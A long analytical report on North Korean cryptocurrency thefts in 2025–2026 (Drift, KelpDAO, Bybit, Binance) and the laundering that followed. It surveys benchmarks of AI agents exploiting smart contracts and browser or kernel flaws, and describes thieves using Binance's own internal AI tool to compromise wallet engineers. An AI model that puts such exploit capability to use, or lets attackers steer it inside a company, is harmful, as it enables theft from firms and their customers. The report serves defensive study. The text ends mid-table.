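Five people shared control of Drift's settings, and any two of them could approve a change. *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026), by the blockchain security company BlockSec, found that the thieves had misled two of the five into signing approvals that would hand over control of the service. Drift had set no waiting period for such changes, so its staff had no time to notice and block the handover. The thieves also used a feature of the Solana blockchain, intended for offline signing, that keeps a signed approval valid indefinitely. When Drift reorganised its group of signers on 27 March, the earlier approvals became void, but the thieves had new ones within three days.

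The deception had started about six months earlier. People who claimed to represent a trading firm approached Drift staff at a conference, met them again at other conferences in several countries, and deposited $1 million of the firm's money with the service. Drift said in its account of the theft, which The Record summarised, that the people its staff had met were not North Korean. Barnhart, the DTEX investigator, said sources close to the case thought two of the three go-betweens had not understood what they were involved in.

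A software flaw may still have helped. ForkLog reports that Drift's team suspected three ways the attackers could have got in, one of them a flaw that could let hidden code run when someone opened a file in an editing program. The attackers posing as traders would still have had to persuade an employee to open their files.

Drift later put the loss at $295 million, about $10 million more than the early estimates. It also reported in June 2026 that Mandiant had attributed the theft to a North Korean group that Mandiant calls UNC6862. Earlier reports had named UNC4736, Mandiant's label for Citrine Sleet.

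KelpDAO lost $292 million from a bridge that ran on technology from another company, LayerZero Labs. Before a bridge releases coins on one blockchain, outside services called verifiers must confirm what happened on the other. KelpDAO relied on a single verifier, which LayerZero Labs ran. According to LayerZero Labs' *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026), the thieves tricked one of its developers into downloading malicious code on 6 March. They used the developer's access to tamper with servers that supplied the verifier's data, and on 18 April the verifier confirmed a transfer that never happened. The security company Runtime Verification noted that the contract worked as designed when it then released the coins.

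The companies disagree about who was responsible for using one verifier. LayerZero Labs says KelpDAO switched from requiring two verifiers to requiring one. KelpDAO says LayerZero approved the arrangement, according to The Defiant, a cryptocurrency news site. The security company OpenZeppelin describes a single verifier as the default setting, although LayerZero's documentation recommended at least two. The Defiant's *LayerZero Admits Mistake in 1/1 DVN Setup Tied to $292M Kelp Hack* reports that LayerZero has since admitted it was wrong to let its verifier act alone for high-value transfers and now refuses to do so.

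In each theft, the thieves used deception to get access or approval, and a design choice let them steal nearly $300 million after one success. Someone who checked only the contract code, with or without AI, would have found nothing to repair. Someone who also reviewed the settings could have noticed the missing delay and the single verifier.

TRM Labs had speculated about AI in April, and by mid-May it was saying that the attackers appeared to have used it to select targets and design exploits, according to Bloomberg's *Hackers Armed With AI Stoke Fears for $130 Billion Crypto Sector* (2026). But TraderTraitor, which investigators blame for the KelpDAO theft, could have noticed without AI that a bridge had only one verifier.

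### Tests on contracts that thieves had already robbed

Researchers usually test AI on smart contracts by replaying old thefts. They copy a blockchain as it stood before a theft, point an AI agent at the vulnerable contract and check whether the agent ends up with more simulated money than it started with. This method makes success easy to measure, but it leaves out a large part of a real thief's work, which is finding the vulnerable contract among many sound ones.

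Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, built an agent called A1 that reads a contract's code, tries attacks and learns from the errors. They tested it on 36 thefts from 2021 to 2025, running each of six language models twice on every theft, for a total of 432 runs. A1 reproduced 26 of the thefts and took $9.33 million in simulated money. One theft accounted for $8.59 million of that, and the other 25 averaged about $30,000. The average cost of a run ranged from a few cents with the cheapest models to $3.59 with OpenAI's o3-pro, which succeeded in 54% of its runs.

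In a project with Anthropic, Xiao, Killian and colleagues built SCONE-bench, a set of 405 smart contracts that thieves had exploited between 2020 and 2025, and published it in December 2025. Ten AI models together exploited 207 of the contracts, for $550.1 million in simulated money. Because a model may have read about an old theft during training, the team also measured results on 34 contracts that thieves attacked only after the models' training data ended. Three of the newest models exploited 19 of these, for up to $4.6 million, and two contracts accounted for 92% of that sum.

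Xiao and colleagues concluded that AI agents could have carried out more than half of the blockchain exploits of 2025 by themselves. Their test excluded thefts that relied on social engineering or stolen keys, the main methods behind North Korea's largest thefts, so the conclusion can apply only to attacks like those they tested.

OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes a test of AI agents on smart contract flaws, built with the investment firm Paradigm. Agents must find, repair or exploit flaws that people had found in 40 security audits. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% at exploiting flaws to drain funds, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5, released about six months earlier. Agents did worse at finding flaws, and the best agent at launch found 45.6%, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*. OpenAI warned that widely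 used contracts get more scrutiny than those in the test and may be harder to exploit. OpenZeppelin (2026) also found that at least four of the test's flaws labelled high severity could not be exploited in practice.

*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) got a very different result using 22 thefts that happened after the release of every model it tested. The best agent found the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases that the researchers could grade. But when five agents each had up to six hours per theft to turn a flaw into a profit, all 110 attempts failed. The agents mostly spent their time reading code and gave up after failed transactions, or could not work out how the contract interacted with others. The paper's advice to keep human auditors involved also suits BlockSec, which sells audits and employs one of the authors.

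Later results suggest that those failures were temporary. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's models on 12 contracts whose exploitation became known after 1 January 2026. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the general public, exploited all 12 and took $35 million in simulated money, about $15 million more than the next-best model. It had eight attempts at each contract, so its score is not directly comparable with those of the agents Peng and colleagues tested.

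| Test | Targets | Best result | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gervais and Zhou | 36 past thefts | 26 reproduced, $9.33 million simulated | up to $3.59 on average |
| Xiao and colleagues, recent thefts | 34 contracts | 19 exploited, up to $4.6 million simulated | – |
| Xiao and colleagues, new contracts | 2,849 contracts with no known flaw | 2 unknown flaws, $3,694 simulated | $1.22 |
| OpenAI | flaws from 40 audits | 71.0% score at draining funds | – |
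| Peng and colleagues | 22 thefts after the models' release | flaw found in 13 of 20, no profitable attack | – |
| Cheng and colleagues | 12 contracts | all 12 exploited, $35 million simulated | – |

Xiao and colleagues estimated that the amount AI models stole in simulated attacks had doubled every 1.3 months over a year. Cheng and colleagues found that it had doubled every 0.7 months for Anthropic's models since late 2025. These rates exaggerate the improvement in skill, because a model can double its total by exploiting one more contract that holds a lot of money. The rise from occasional successes to 12 out of 12 is better evidence of progress.

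Human experts can also make an agent much more effective. In an EVMbench experiment that Peng and colleagues cite, hints raised an agent's score at exploiting flaws from 65.2% to 95.7%. North Korea's best hackers could presumably provide similar guidance, so testing an agent alone may understate what those hackers could do with it.

### Searching for unknown flaws

In October 2025, Xiao and colleagues ran two agents on contracts with no known attacks. They started with about 9.4 million contracts deployed on one blockchain over six months and narrowed them to 2,849, mainly by requiring public code, recent trading and at least $1,000 in available funds. Each agent found two previously unknown flaws, worth $3,694 in simulation. Running GPT-5 on all 2,849 contracts cost $3,476.

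A search like this is profitable if the average haul exceeds the cost of finding one exploitable contract, which is the cost per scan divided by the share of contracts that are exploitable. Here a scan cost $1.22, and two of 2,849 contracts, or 0.07%, were exploitable. The thief would spend about $1,738 for each success and steal an average of $1,847, leaving a profit of $109. That figure excludes wages and the cost of laundering, which could easily use it up.

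Other people also found both flaws. An anonymous volunteer rescued the money that one flaw put at risk and returned it to its owners. Four days after the agent discovered the other flaw, an attacker used it to take about $1,000. Nobody has established whether that attacker used AI. When several people are searching the same contracts, a thief cannot count on being the first to find a flaw.

### Browsers and operating systems

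Thieves can use flaws in ordinary software to get into an employee's computer with less deception, or none. Cheng and colleagues report two tests of how well models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. One, ExploitBench, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, contains 41 repaired flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. Mythos Preview gained full control of V8 using 21 of them. The only other model to gain full control did so with two flaws and needed specialised tools.

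ExploitGym is a set of 898 patched flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and other widely used programs. With two hours per task and some security protections switched off, Mythos Preview broke in through the intended flaw in 157 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, did so in 15. Mythos Preview succeeded in another 69 tasks by using a flaw other than the one it was given, which suggests that it could also find flaws on its own.

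In both tests, the developers had already fixed the flaws, and the models received information about them. An attacker is in much the same position when a company has published a fix that many users have not installed. A model that quickly turns published fixes into attacks would leave those users less time to install them. Finding unknown flaws is a separate skill, but the public demonstrations of 2026 showed models doing that in mature software too.

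Anthropic gave defenders early access to Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models of similar ability to become widely available within six to twelve months, and the six-month mark passed in late November. It is less clear how much attackers already use AI to find flaws. Google caught TraderTraitor using Gemini to research software flaws in 2025, but this does not show that the research led to an attack. Thieves using AI to find flaws could explain the record number of contract hacks in early 2026, but so could a larger supply of carelessly written contracts or more thieves looking for them.

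### Attackers and defenders with the same tools

Assuming that one contract in 1,000 had a suitable flaw, Gervais and Zhou calculated that an attacker who searches with A1 can make a profit once an exploit is worth $6,000, while a defender needs $60,000. One would expect this tenfold gap if the defender receives a tenth of the sum at risk as a reward and the thief takes all of it.

That comparison fits people who search other companies' contracts for rewards, but a contract's own developer is in a much better position. The developer has only one contract to scan and could lose everything in it. At the prices Xiao and colleagues paid, one scan costs $1.22, while a thief spends about $1,738 to find a vulnerable contract. The developer can also scan the contract before putting it on the blockchain, before anyone can steal from it.

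However, a contract can still have flaws after a clean scan. In tests by Peng and colleagues, the best agent found only 57 of EVMbench's 120 flaws. The researchers didn't measure false alarms, which take up developers' time. Agents were best at catching simple, familiar mistakes, so scans should remove many of the easiest targets but leave flaws that depend on how several contracts interact.

Speed matters as well. Gervais and Zhou measured how long 19 past flaws had existed before thieves used them, and simulated what would happen if a defender started the analysis late. Their summary gives success rates of 86–89% with no delay and 6–21% after a week, but these figures measure different things. The higher range is only the chance that the analysis finishes before the theft, while the lower one also includes the chance that the model finds a working exploit. Measured the same way, the best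 model's chance falls from 46.5% to 21.0%. That is still a large drop, and most of it comes in the first day. (The paper's text says that half the flaws lasted more than 24 days, but its own delay figures fit 24 hours.)

Finding a flaw in time doesn't help if nobody can repair it. Some contracts have a way to pause or replace the code, but others are permanent by design. For example, nobody, including the company, can pause or change LayerZero's core contract on each blockchain. This protects users from a thief who takes over the company's accounts, but it also lets attackers search the same code for flaws with each more capable model that comes out. The owners of the money can still move it elsewhere if someone warns them. Xiao and colleagues could not reach the developers of either vulnerable contract they found.

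### Are small contracts worth attacking?

Carlini and colleagues predicted that AI would make neglected software worth attacking, and the evidence from smart contracts partly supports this. In October 2025, searching small contracts barely paid. Xiao and colleagues also found that, over about six months of new Claude models, the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) needed for a successful exploit fell by roughly two-thirds. If the cost of a scan fell by the same proportion, the average haul needed to break even would drop from $1,738 to about $580. More small contracts would then be worth attacking, and the rise in contract attacks in 2026 is consistent with this.

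For North Korea, though, the sums are tiny. Matching the $285 million that TRM Labs says the thieves took from Drift would take about 154,000 successful attacks at $1,847 each, even if the scans cost nothing. At the rate Xiao and colleagues found flaws, that would mean searching some 220 million contracts of the kind they selected, but they found only 2,849 such contracts in six months on one blockchain. Better timing could raise the return, since one of their two flaws would have been worth nearly $19,000 a few months earlier, but not by enough to match the Drift theft.

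Flaws are worth the most in contracts that hold a lot of money. In November 2025, a thief stole more than $120 million from the trading service Balancer through an error in how its code rounded numbers. Xiao and colleagues found that an exploit's earnings depended mainly on how much money the contract held, and had no meaningful link to the exploit's complexity. The 12 contracts that Mythos Preview exploited were worth an average of almost $3 million each in simulation. If AI raises North Korea's income from code flaws, most of the increase will probably come from contracts like these. Their owners also have the most reason to run the same models first to find the flaws.

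## Taking control of an exchange's wallets: Bybit and Binance

In the two largest cryptocurrency thefts on record, from Bybit in February 2025 and from Binance in October 2026, the thieves got each exchange to sign the transfers itself, without stealing keys or exploiting a flaw in a smart contract. At Bybit, they deceived the people who signed the transfers. Binance used a program to sign, and the thieves got into the system that controlled what the program signed.

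### Why a hacked laptop is not enough

An engineer's laptop at an exchange may hold code, messages and login details, but it shouldn't hold the keys to customers' coins. Exchanges keep the keys on separate systems, often in hardware designed to prevent copying. A thief who controls the laptop must also get into these systems, which should accept connections from only a few people and machines. The thief then needs permission to submit a transfer or change the software. A transfer also needs a valid signature, and the exchange may block or delay it if it is unusually large or goes to an unfamiliar address.

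Exchanges let their hot wallets pay out customers' withdrawals without a person's approval, because having several people sign each one would be far too slow (Donnelly 2026, *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened*). Binance's largest hot wallet on the Ethereum blockchain had sent 18.9 million transactions. Checking each one for ten seconds would take a person 52,500 hours, or about 26 years of full-time work.

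A program called a signing service signs the transfers instead. It keeps the key from leaking, but it signs any request that passes its checks, so thieves who can send it acceptable requests don't need the key itself. The Bangladesh Bank thieves were in a similar position, but a blockchain transfer doesn't go through other banks that might stop it.

### Bybit, February 2025

On or about 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in coins from a cold wallet at Bybit, a kind of wallet that is supposed to be safer. That was nearly twice the total for all of 2024 that TRM Labs' *The Bybit Hack* attributes to North Korea, about $800 million, with at least moderate confidence.

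The FBI's notice attributes the theft to TraderTraitor but does not describe the break-in. Private investigators traced it to Safe, an outside supplier whose software Bybit's staff used to review and sign transfers from a shared wallet. The thieves had compromised a developer at Safe and used that access to tamper with the page where staff approved transfers, which TRM Labs calls the signing interface. The signers saw what looked like an ordinary transfer, but what they approved gave the thieves the coins. The authorized staff had signed with the correct keys, which helps explain why the first responders wrongly suspected the signers' computers.

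Requiring several signatures protects a wallet only if one signer can catch a false request that another misses. If each of three signers has a 10% chance of missing a false request and they check it independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1%. If they all rely on the same altered page, they will probably all miss it, and a fourth signer who reads that page adds almost no protection. Thieves appear to have fooled the signers at WazirX in a similar way seven months before the Bybit theft.

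A better defence is to give signers a second device, running software from a different supplier, that shows what a transfer will do. The thieves would then have to make two unrelated products display the same false transfer. Training Bybit's staff to recognise false recruiters would not have helped, because the compromised developer worked for another company.

### Binance, June to October 2026

Binance at first described a simpler break-in than the one it later reported. Its *Security Incident Update*, published on 30 October within hours of the theft, suggested that one engineer's laptop had given the attacker access to a service that could submit withdrawals. The exchange had found no evidence that any keys had leaked. On 3 November it published a longer account, describing three compromised engineers and a campaign that had begun in June. Muncaster (2026) summarises that account in *Fake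 Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*.

In June, an engineer who worked on Binance's wallets clicked on a malicious search advertisement and installed a tampered copy of a common programming tool. Binance noticed the problem, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's passwords and other credentials. But the thieves had already learned what work the engineer and their colleagues did, and these measures couldn't undo that.

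In September, someone posing as a project director contacted a second engineer, whose job-site profile showed he worked at Binance. A supposed human resources representative held the first interview and, to build trust, shared a social media account with personal photos and videos. A second interviewer claimed to be the chief executive of a company that did not exist, according to Claims Journal's *Binance Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews in $6.3 Billion Heist* (2026). The engineer was told to download a test assignment and did so on his work computer. The assignment contained malware that the computer's security software failed to detect.

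In Binance's account of the theft, the other two engineers have job titles that mention wallets but this one does not, so the thieves probably still lacked a direct route to the money. On 20 October they used his computer to reach one of Binance's internal AI tools, and used that tool to compromise the two wallet engineers. One was the engineer from June, whose replacement computer held a credential for installing new software on the wallet systems. On 29 October the thieves logged in to the other wallet engineer's computer, used the stolen credential and started a program of their own. Soon afterwards Binance's hot wallets began sending them money.

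The June incident may be one of the 57 attacks that Binance says it blocked in 2026. If so, an attack that Binance counted as blocked helped the thieves choose their targets for the successful one.

Outsiders can check the last part of this account on public blockchains. TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack* (2026) also concludes that the evidence points to the systems that sign for the hot wallets, and counts transfers on ten blockchains. The earlier steps leave no trace on a blockchain, so the public account of them comes from Binance. Binance has an interest in stressing the attackers' skill, and the attackers destroyed some of the evidence. Still, the account includes details that embarrass Binance, such as a powerful credential on a laptop the thieves could reach.

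### Months, hours and minutes

News reports give very different durations for the Binance theft because they cover different parts of it. Sabin cites TRM Labs' finding that the hackers started preparing only 36 hours before the attack, and Donnelly gives a figure of about 37 hours. Both figures include only the hackers' activity on public blockchains, where they set up and rehearsed the transfers. By then they had been inside Binance's computers for at least a week, having first broken into one in June.

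The sources also give slightly different start times for the theft. Binance puts the first transfers at 20:05 UTC. Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) puts them at around 4:20 p.m. Eastern Time (20:20 UTC). Donnelly dates the largest single transfer, worth about $2.5 billion, to 20:24, so Chainalysis may have timed the theft from that transfer.

The thieves took most of the money within about 20 minutes of the first transfer. Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026) reports that unauthorised withdrawals continued for nearly four hours. Both can be true if the thieves took the rest over the following hours. Chainalysis also describes a separate period of nearly 20 minutes in which the thieves swapped some of the stolen stablecoins for another currency.

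| Time (UTC) | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| June | A wallet engineer installs tampered software | Binance, in Muncaster |
| September | A false recruiter contacts a second engineer | Binance, in Muncaster |
| 20 October | The thieves use an internal AI tool to reach two wallet engineers | Binance, in Muncaster |
| 28 October, morning | Preparation becomes visible on public blockchains | TRM Labs, in Sabin; Donnelly |
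| 29 October, 17:15 to 19:56 | The thieves use a wallet engineer's computer to start their program | Binance, in Muncaster |
| 20:05 | The first transfers leave | Binance, in Muncaster |
| about 20:25 | Most of the money has gone | Donnelly |
| 21:14 | Freezing of the stolen coins begins | Chainalysis |
| shortly before midnight | Unauthorised withdrawals end, if they lasted nearly four hours | Radar Digital |

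The thieves spent more than four months preparing and then took most of the money in 20 minutes. Binance therefore had many chances to catch them before 29 October but very little time once the transfers began. The new wallets and small test transfers were visible beforehand, but they would have been hard to recognise as a threat to Binance because both are common on public blockchains.

### Limits on transfers and on laptops

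A limit on how much a hot wallet can pay out reduces losses even if no one notices the theft. If an exchange's systems had released no more than $100 million an hour without a person's approval, thieves could have taken about $115 million in the 69 minutes between the first transfer and the first freezes. That is less than 2% of what Binance lost. Similar caps and delays kept the Munchables thieves from cashing out more than a tiny part of what they stole.

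A strict limit can delay customers who rush to withdraw their money after bad news. Binance reported $3.6 billion in net outflows after the theft, and with such a limit many of those customers would have had to wait for staff to approve larger payments. They had to wait anyway, because Binance stopped all withdrawals for almost two days. The limit also has to run on a system that the thieves can't change. At Binance, the thieves could install software on the wallet systems, so a limit that ran there might have failed too.

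An exchange can also keep less money in its hot wallets. Binance's largest hot wallet on Ethereum held more than $2.5 billion. Moving most of that to cold wallets would have reduced the loss, however skilled the thieves were. But the exchange would have had to refill the hot wallet more often, and thieves might deceive the people who sign each refill.

Cheaper measures could help protect against fake interviews. Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that engineers can't reliably spot a false employer, because real coding interviews also involve running unfamiliar code. He advised running it on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user can delete afterwards. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra told Muncaster that companies need controls on what staff can download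 and run, though he admitted that developers' laptops are among the hardest to lock down without disrupting their work.

Segal also suggested that companies promise in advance not to punish employees who run something harmful while looking for another job. Without that promise, an engineer who becomes suspicious after an interview has a personal reason to say nothing. He did not claim that this happened at Binance, but several weeks passed there between the interviews and the theft, long enough that an early report could make a great difference.

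### Binance's own AI tool

Many companies give their staff AI tools that can search internal documents and code, and some can also run commands. The more systems such a tool can reach, the more useful it is to employees. An attacker who takes over an employee's computer can use the tool as that employee, and may reach systems through it that the employee cannot reach directly.

Segal considers this the new element in the Binance theft. He said "None of it required a model" about the other steps, which included the tampered programming tool, the false recruiter and the stolen credentials. He called the theft the first large incident in which the public record shows misuse of a victim's own AI tools. His company sells a system for detecting suspicious activity on Zoom calls, which gives him an interest in the subject, but his advice on fake interviews was to rely on where code runs instead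 of on detection.

In Muncaster's summary, Binance does not explain how the tool helped the thieves. They may have used it only as a trusted connection to other employees' computers, in which case an ordinary administration program with the same permissions would have worked just as well. Or they may have instructed the model to do some of their work, such as finding out how the wallet systems worked or running code on a colleague's machine. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests that excessive permissions were at least part of the problem.

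If the thieves did give the model instructions, they had advantages over using a public chatbot. An internal tool may already have access to the company's code and documents. An AI developer that bans accounts linked to North Korea would also have trouble spotting the misuse, since the requests would come from a legitimate customer's engineer. The company that runs the tool is better placed to prevent such misuse. It can limit the tool to its user's own access and require a second person's approval before the tool changes anything on someone else's computer.

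### Did the thieves use AI models of their own?

Richard Teng, Binance's co-chief executive, said the attackers had combined fake interviews, disguised malware, compromised devices and "AI techniques", Claims Journal reported. Teng was probably referring to the "compromised internal AI tooling" mentioned in the exchange's written account, rather than to attackers using AI models of their own. The written account has a very similar list and mentions no other use of AI.

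Investigators have better evidence of automation than of an AI agent, mainly because the transfers were so fast. Binance says the thieves triggered a script, a program that carries out prepared steps, which is enough to explain the speed. A script would also suit the task better, because the thieves could test it in advance, while an agent that decided each step during the theft would be slower and less predictable. An AI model may have helped write the script, but the speed of the transfers isn't evidence of who or what wrote it.

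The security experts Constantin cites from Bloomberg inferred that the hackers had used AI from the complexity and precision of recent attacks, including the one on Binance. The article appeared on 2 November, the day before Binance described the interviews and the internal AI tool, so the experts were judging mainly by the result and earlier thefts. Recent practice could explain the precision, since Donnelly reports that North Korea had robbed the exchange Bitget in the same way weeks before.

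The thieves may still have used AI. Segal's remark concerns what the attack required, and people often use AI models for work they could do themselves. TraderTraitor had already used AI models for other work, and its operators probably didn't stop during their most ambitious campaign. The traces they destroyed may have included evidence of AI use.

AI developers could provide better evidence. If one of them matched an account to the Binance hackers, its records might show what the hackers had asked for and when. Investigators might also recover malware that contains instructions for a model, or the logs of Binance's internal tool. The evidence published so far makes it likely that the thieves used AI for some routine work, but it doesn't establish that AI made the theft possible or much larger.

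### What AI could have changed

The Bybit theft is a useful baseline because it took place in February 2025, before AI models became much better at hacking. The thieves stole $1.5 billion by compromising a supplier, altering its software and deceiving several signers, with at most limited help from AI models.

Binance lost more than four times as much. The size of the loss depended largely on how much money Binance kept in hot wallets, which a program could empty, so it is a poor measure of how capable the thieves had become. If they had used the same method against an exchange with $100 million in its hot wallets, they could have taken no more than $100 million.

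AI could have saved the thieves time before both thefts. It might have saved the most time once they were inside, because every exchange has its own wallet systems and an outsider has to learn how they work. At Binance, the thieves took the money nine days after they reached the wallet engineers' computers. A model that reads unfamiliar code quickly could help an experienced team work that fast, or let a less experienced team attempt the same kind of theft. But the thieves may already have known a good deal about Binance's systems by then, since they had first broken into a wallet engineer's computer in June.

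Other parts of these thefts depended on the victims. A model can't produce a valid signature without the key, so the thieves needed Bybit's signers to open the altered page and approve a transfer, and they needed Binance's signing service to accept their requests. At Binance, an engineer also had to run a stranger's code on a work computer. AI can help thieves approach more engineers, which makes it more likely that one will run their code, but it doesn't increase the amount held in the wallets they reach.

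If AI is shortening the work hackers do inside exchanges, large thefts should become more frequent, even if none is as big as the one at Binance. This fits the record for 2026, when Drift, KelpDAO, Bitget and Binance each lost more than $280 million to North Korean hackers. Among the named cases from 2025, only Bybit lost that much. But several groups were involved, so more staff or more practice could explain the increase just as well as AI.

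## Laundering: moving stolen coins and turning them into money

Thieves who have emptied an exchange's wallets must still move the coins before anyone can freeze them and find someone who will pay for them. Software can do most of the moving, but a sale needs a buyer who accepts that the authorities may trace and seize the coins. After the Binance theft, other companies froze nearly half of the coins within four days. The thieves or their launderers kept control of most of the rest, but by late November they seemed to have turned little of it into money.

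### How fast thieves moved coins in 2025

The tracing company Global Ledger timed what happened after 255 cryptocurrency hacks in 2025 by thieves of all kinds (*The 2026 Laundering Race Report*, 2026). The thieves first moved the coins 17 hours after the hack on average, and the public learned of the hack about 19 hours later. In roughly three-quarters of cases, the coins had moved before anyone announced the theft. The first coins reached an exchange or a mixer (a service that pools many people's coins to hide whose are whose) about five days after the hack, and the last ones after about nine days.

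Between the first and second halves of the year, the average wait before thieves first moved stolen coins grew from 15 hours to nearly 19, and the average time until the last deposit grew from 8 days to 10.6. Global Ledger thinks thieves became more cautious because news of hacks came out sooner. It also announced that thieves had doubled their speed during the year, but that claim compares only the fastest hack in each half, at four seconds in the first and two in the second.

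Even the nine-day average probably understates how long laundering takes. By Global Ledger's figures, thieves made a last deposit in only about 56% of the hacks, so the average seems to leave out those who were still waiting or had given up. Global Ledger also stops counting when coins reach a mixer, because tracing becomes unreliable there, but a deposit at a mixer isn't a sale. The company sells monitoring software, which gives it a reason to describe laundering as a race, though its own averages suggest that thieves are more patient.

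Thieves sent $453 million directly from hacks to exchanges in the first half of the year and $77 million in the second. Global Ledger attributes this nearly sixfold drop to exchanges becoming more likely to block the deposits. But its other figures imply that thieves stole about three times as much in the first half, so as a share of stolen funds, direct deposits fell by about half, from about 15% to about 7%.

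North Korea's theft from Bybit dominates the figures for the first half. Five days after the theft, the FBI (2025) reported that the thieves had spread coins over thousands of addresses on several blockchains. The analysis firm SpotOnChain found that they had laundered about $250 million of ether, a fifth of what they stole, in under four days, according to CryptoSlate's *FBI confirms North Korea-backed Lazarus hackers stole $1.5 billion from Bybit*. Global Ledger later counted $1.38 billion from Bybit, about 95% of the total, passing through bridges, so the thieves did eventually move most of the coins that sat still in the first week.

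They moved quickly after the KelpDAO theft too. Within three days, they had moved about $175 million into two new wallets and were sending it through several services that make funds harder to trace, according to the security firm Cyvers (Bloomberg, *Hackers Behind $300 Million Crypto Theft Now Laundering Loot*, 2026).

### Programs at work after the Binance theft

In the first four days after the Binance theft, the tracing company Elliptic counted about 12,000 wallets, 11 blockchains and 40,000 transactions used in the laundering. Greig reported that the launderers were moving funds to a new wallet every 25 seconds. Most of this activity was on the Tron blockchain, where it peaked at 1,300 operations an hour, according to Radar Digital's *Binance* (2026).

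Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026) reports that by 20 November Elliptic's count had grown to more than 27,000 wallets, at least 16 blockchains and 90,000 transactions. The launderers averaged about 10,000 transactions a day in the first four days and fewer than 3,000 a day after that.

Tom Robinson, Elliptic's co-founder, thought ordinary programs did this work under human oversight. "Nothing we have seen demonstrates an AI agent making decisions," he wrote. He thought so because the transfers came at regular intervals and in preset amounts, and the launderers' software retried operations that failed. An AI agent that chose its own steps would probably react to failures in more varied ways.

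Pierce Vaughn of Chainalysis similarly told Greig that the launderers had prepared their procedures in advance. Each stage, he said, started when a wallet received funds or when "liquidity" became available, meaning that enough people were offering the other kind of coin for a large swap to go through. A program that made decisions faster would still have to wait for liquidity.

As with the script that emptied Binance's wallets, the blockchain record doesn't show whether an AI model helped to write these programs.

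### How much money gets through

A program can create wallets almost for free, so the number of wallets is a poor measure of success. The value that reaches the later stages of laundering is a better measure, though companies define those stages differently.

The analysis firm Bitquery traced about $208 million from Binance that the thieves had laundered or moved towards cash-out within two and a half days, and about $333 million within the first week, according to Lacsina, in *Binance hackers used over 10,000 wallets to move stolen billions*. Later in November, the launderers began to send much more bitcoin through coinjoins, a form of mixing in which many users combine their payments into a single transaction. Elliptic counted only about 28 bitcoins mixed in this way by 2 November, but 2,310 by 20 November, worth $149 million. Reiner (2026), in *Binance hack*, gives Elliptic's figure from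 23 November as 3,930 bitcoins, worth $247 million. (Reiner presents the 2,310 as a further amount, but the dates suggest that it is an earlier total.)

| Theft and period | Value | Average per day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bybit, first four days | about $250 million laundered | at least $62 million | SpotOnChain, in CryptoSlate |
| Binance, first two and a half days | about $208 million laundered or moved towards cash-out | $83 million | Bitquery, in Lacsina |
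| Binance, rest of the first week | about $125 million laundered or moved towards cash-out | $28 million | Bitquery, in Lacsina |
| Binance, 20 to 23 November | about $98 million sent through coinjoins | $33 million | Elliptic, in Radar Digital and Reiner |

The thieves took more than four times as much from Binance as from Bybit, but the daily amounts laundered in the two cases are of the same order. If launderers could handle any sum, the Binance figures would probably be several times higher. This is some evidence that laundering capacity is limited to tens of millions of dollars a day. The evidence isn't strong, because three companies produced these figures by different methods, and the launderers may have chosen to move more slowly than they could while the whole industry was watching.

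Mixing hides a coin among other people's coins, so it gives less cover when stolen coins make up a large part of the pool. At $33 million a day, the launderers would need about ten weeks to mix the $2.35 billion that Elliptic still found on 20 November in addresses linked to the theft. That is a short time for a government that spent four months preparing the theft.

But waiting can be expensive. EconoTimes' *Elliptic Traces $175 Million in Binance Theft Into Bitcoin (BTC)* (2026) reported that on 7 November Elliptic traced about $175 million of the stolen assets into roughly 2,300 bitcoins, which implies a price of about $76,000 each. The figures for 20 November imply about $64,500. The thieves had not touched the 18,270 bitcoins they took directly from Binance. If the implied prices are right, those coins lost about $210 million in value in two weeks, half as much as FaceStealer brought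 in over eighteen months.

### Who can freeze which coins

A stablecoin's issuer controls the smart contract behind it and can usually make that contract refuse transfers from a particular address. Tether, which issues the stablecoin USDT, froze stolen coins on the Ethereum blockchain 37 minutes after they arrived. Circle, which issues USDC, blocked $823 million before the thieves had converted any of it, according to Radar Digital. The issuers of some other tokens have similar powers.

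Bitcoin and ether have no issuer, so only a company that receives them from the thief, such as an exchange, can freeze them. This is why the thieves hurried to swap stablecoins for other currencies during the theft, and why the FBI soon saw them converting most of the stolen assets into ether.

Some blockchains lie between these cases. Arbitrum, a network that runs on top of Ethereum, has a Security Council with emergency powers, and the council moved stolen coins from one of the thieves' addresses to a protected wallet. The coins can leave that wallet only if holders of the network's token vote to release them.

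Freezing worked only in the early days. Elliptic put the frozen total at $2.85 billion on both 2 November and 20 November, while the launderers made another 50,000 transactions between those dates. Almost everything that anyone could freeze had an issuer or had passed through a company, and those companies acted in the first few days. The remaining coins were mostly bitcoin and ether, which have no issuer.

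Cynthia Kaiser, a former deputy director at the FBI, thought that about half the stolen money had moved so many times that recovering more would be incredibly difficult. But Bitquery found much of the bitcoin and ether still in identifiable wallets after a week, and the 18,270 bitcoins had not moved at all. Investigators know where these coins are, but gaining legal and technical control of them is difficult, and they cannot take them without the key.

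### Reconciling the frozen sums

News reports give at least five different figures for how much the authorities and companies have saved from the Binance theft. Most of the differences come from rounding, dates and the meaning of words such as "seized".

The US Justice Department said on 12 November that it had obtained court authorisation to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion. A passage quoted in TechRadar's *FBI seizes tools used by North Korean hackers* shows that this sum is part of the more than $2.7 billion that the government and private companies had together frozen.

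| Sum | Date in 2026 | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
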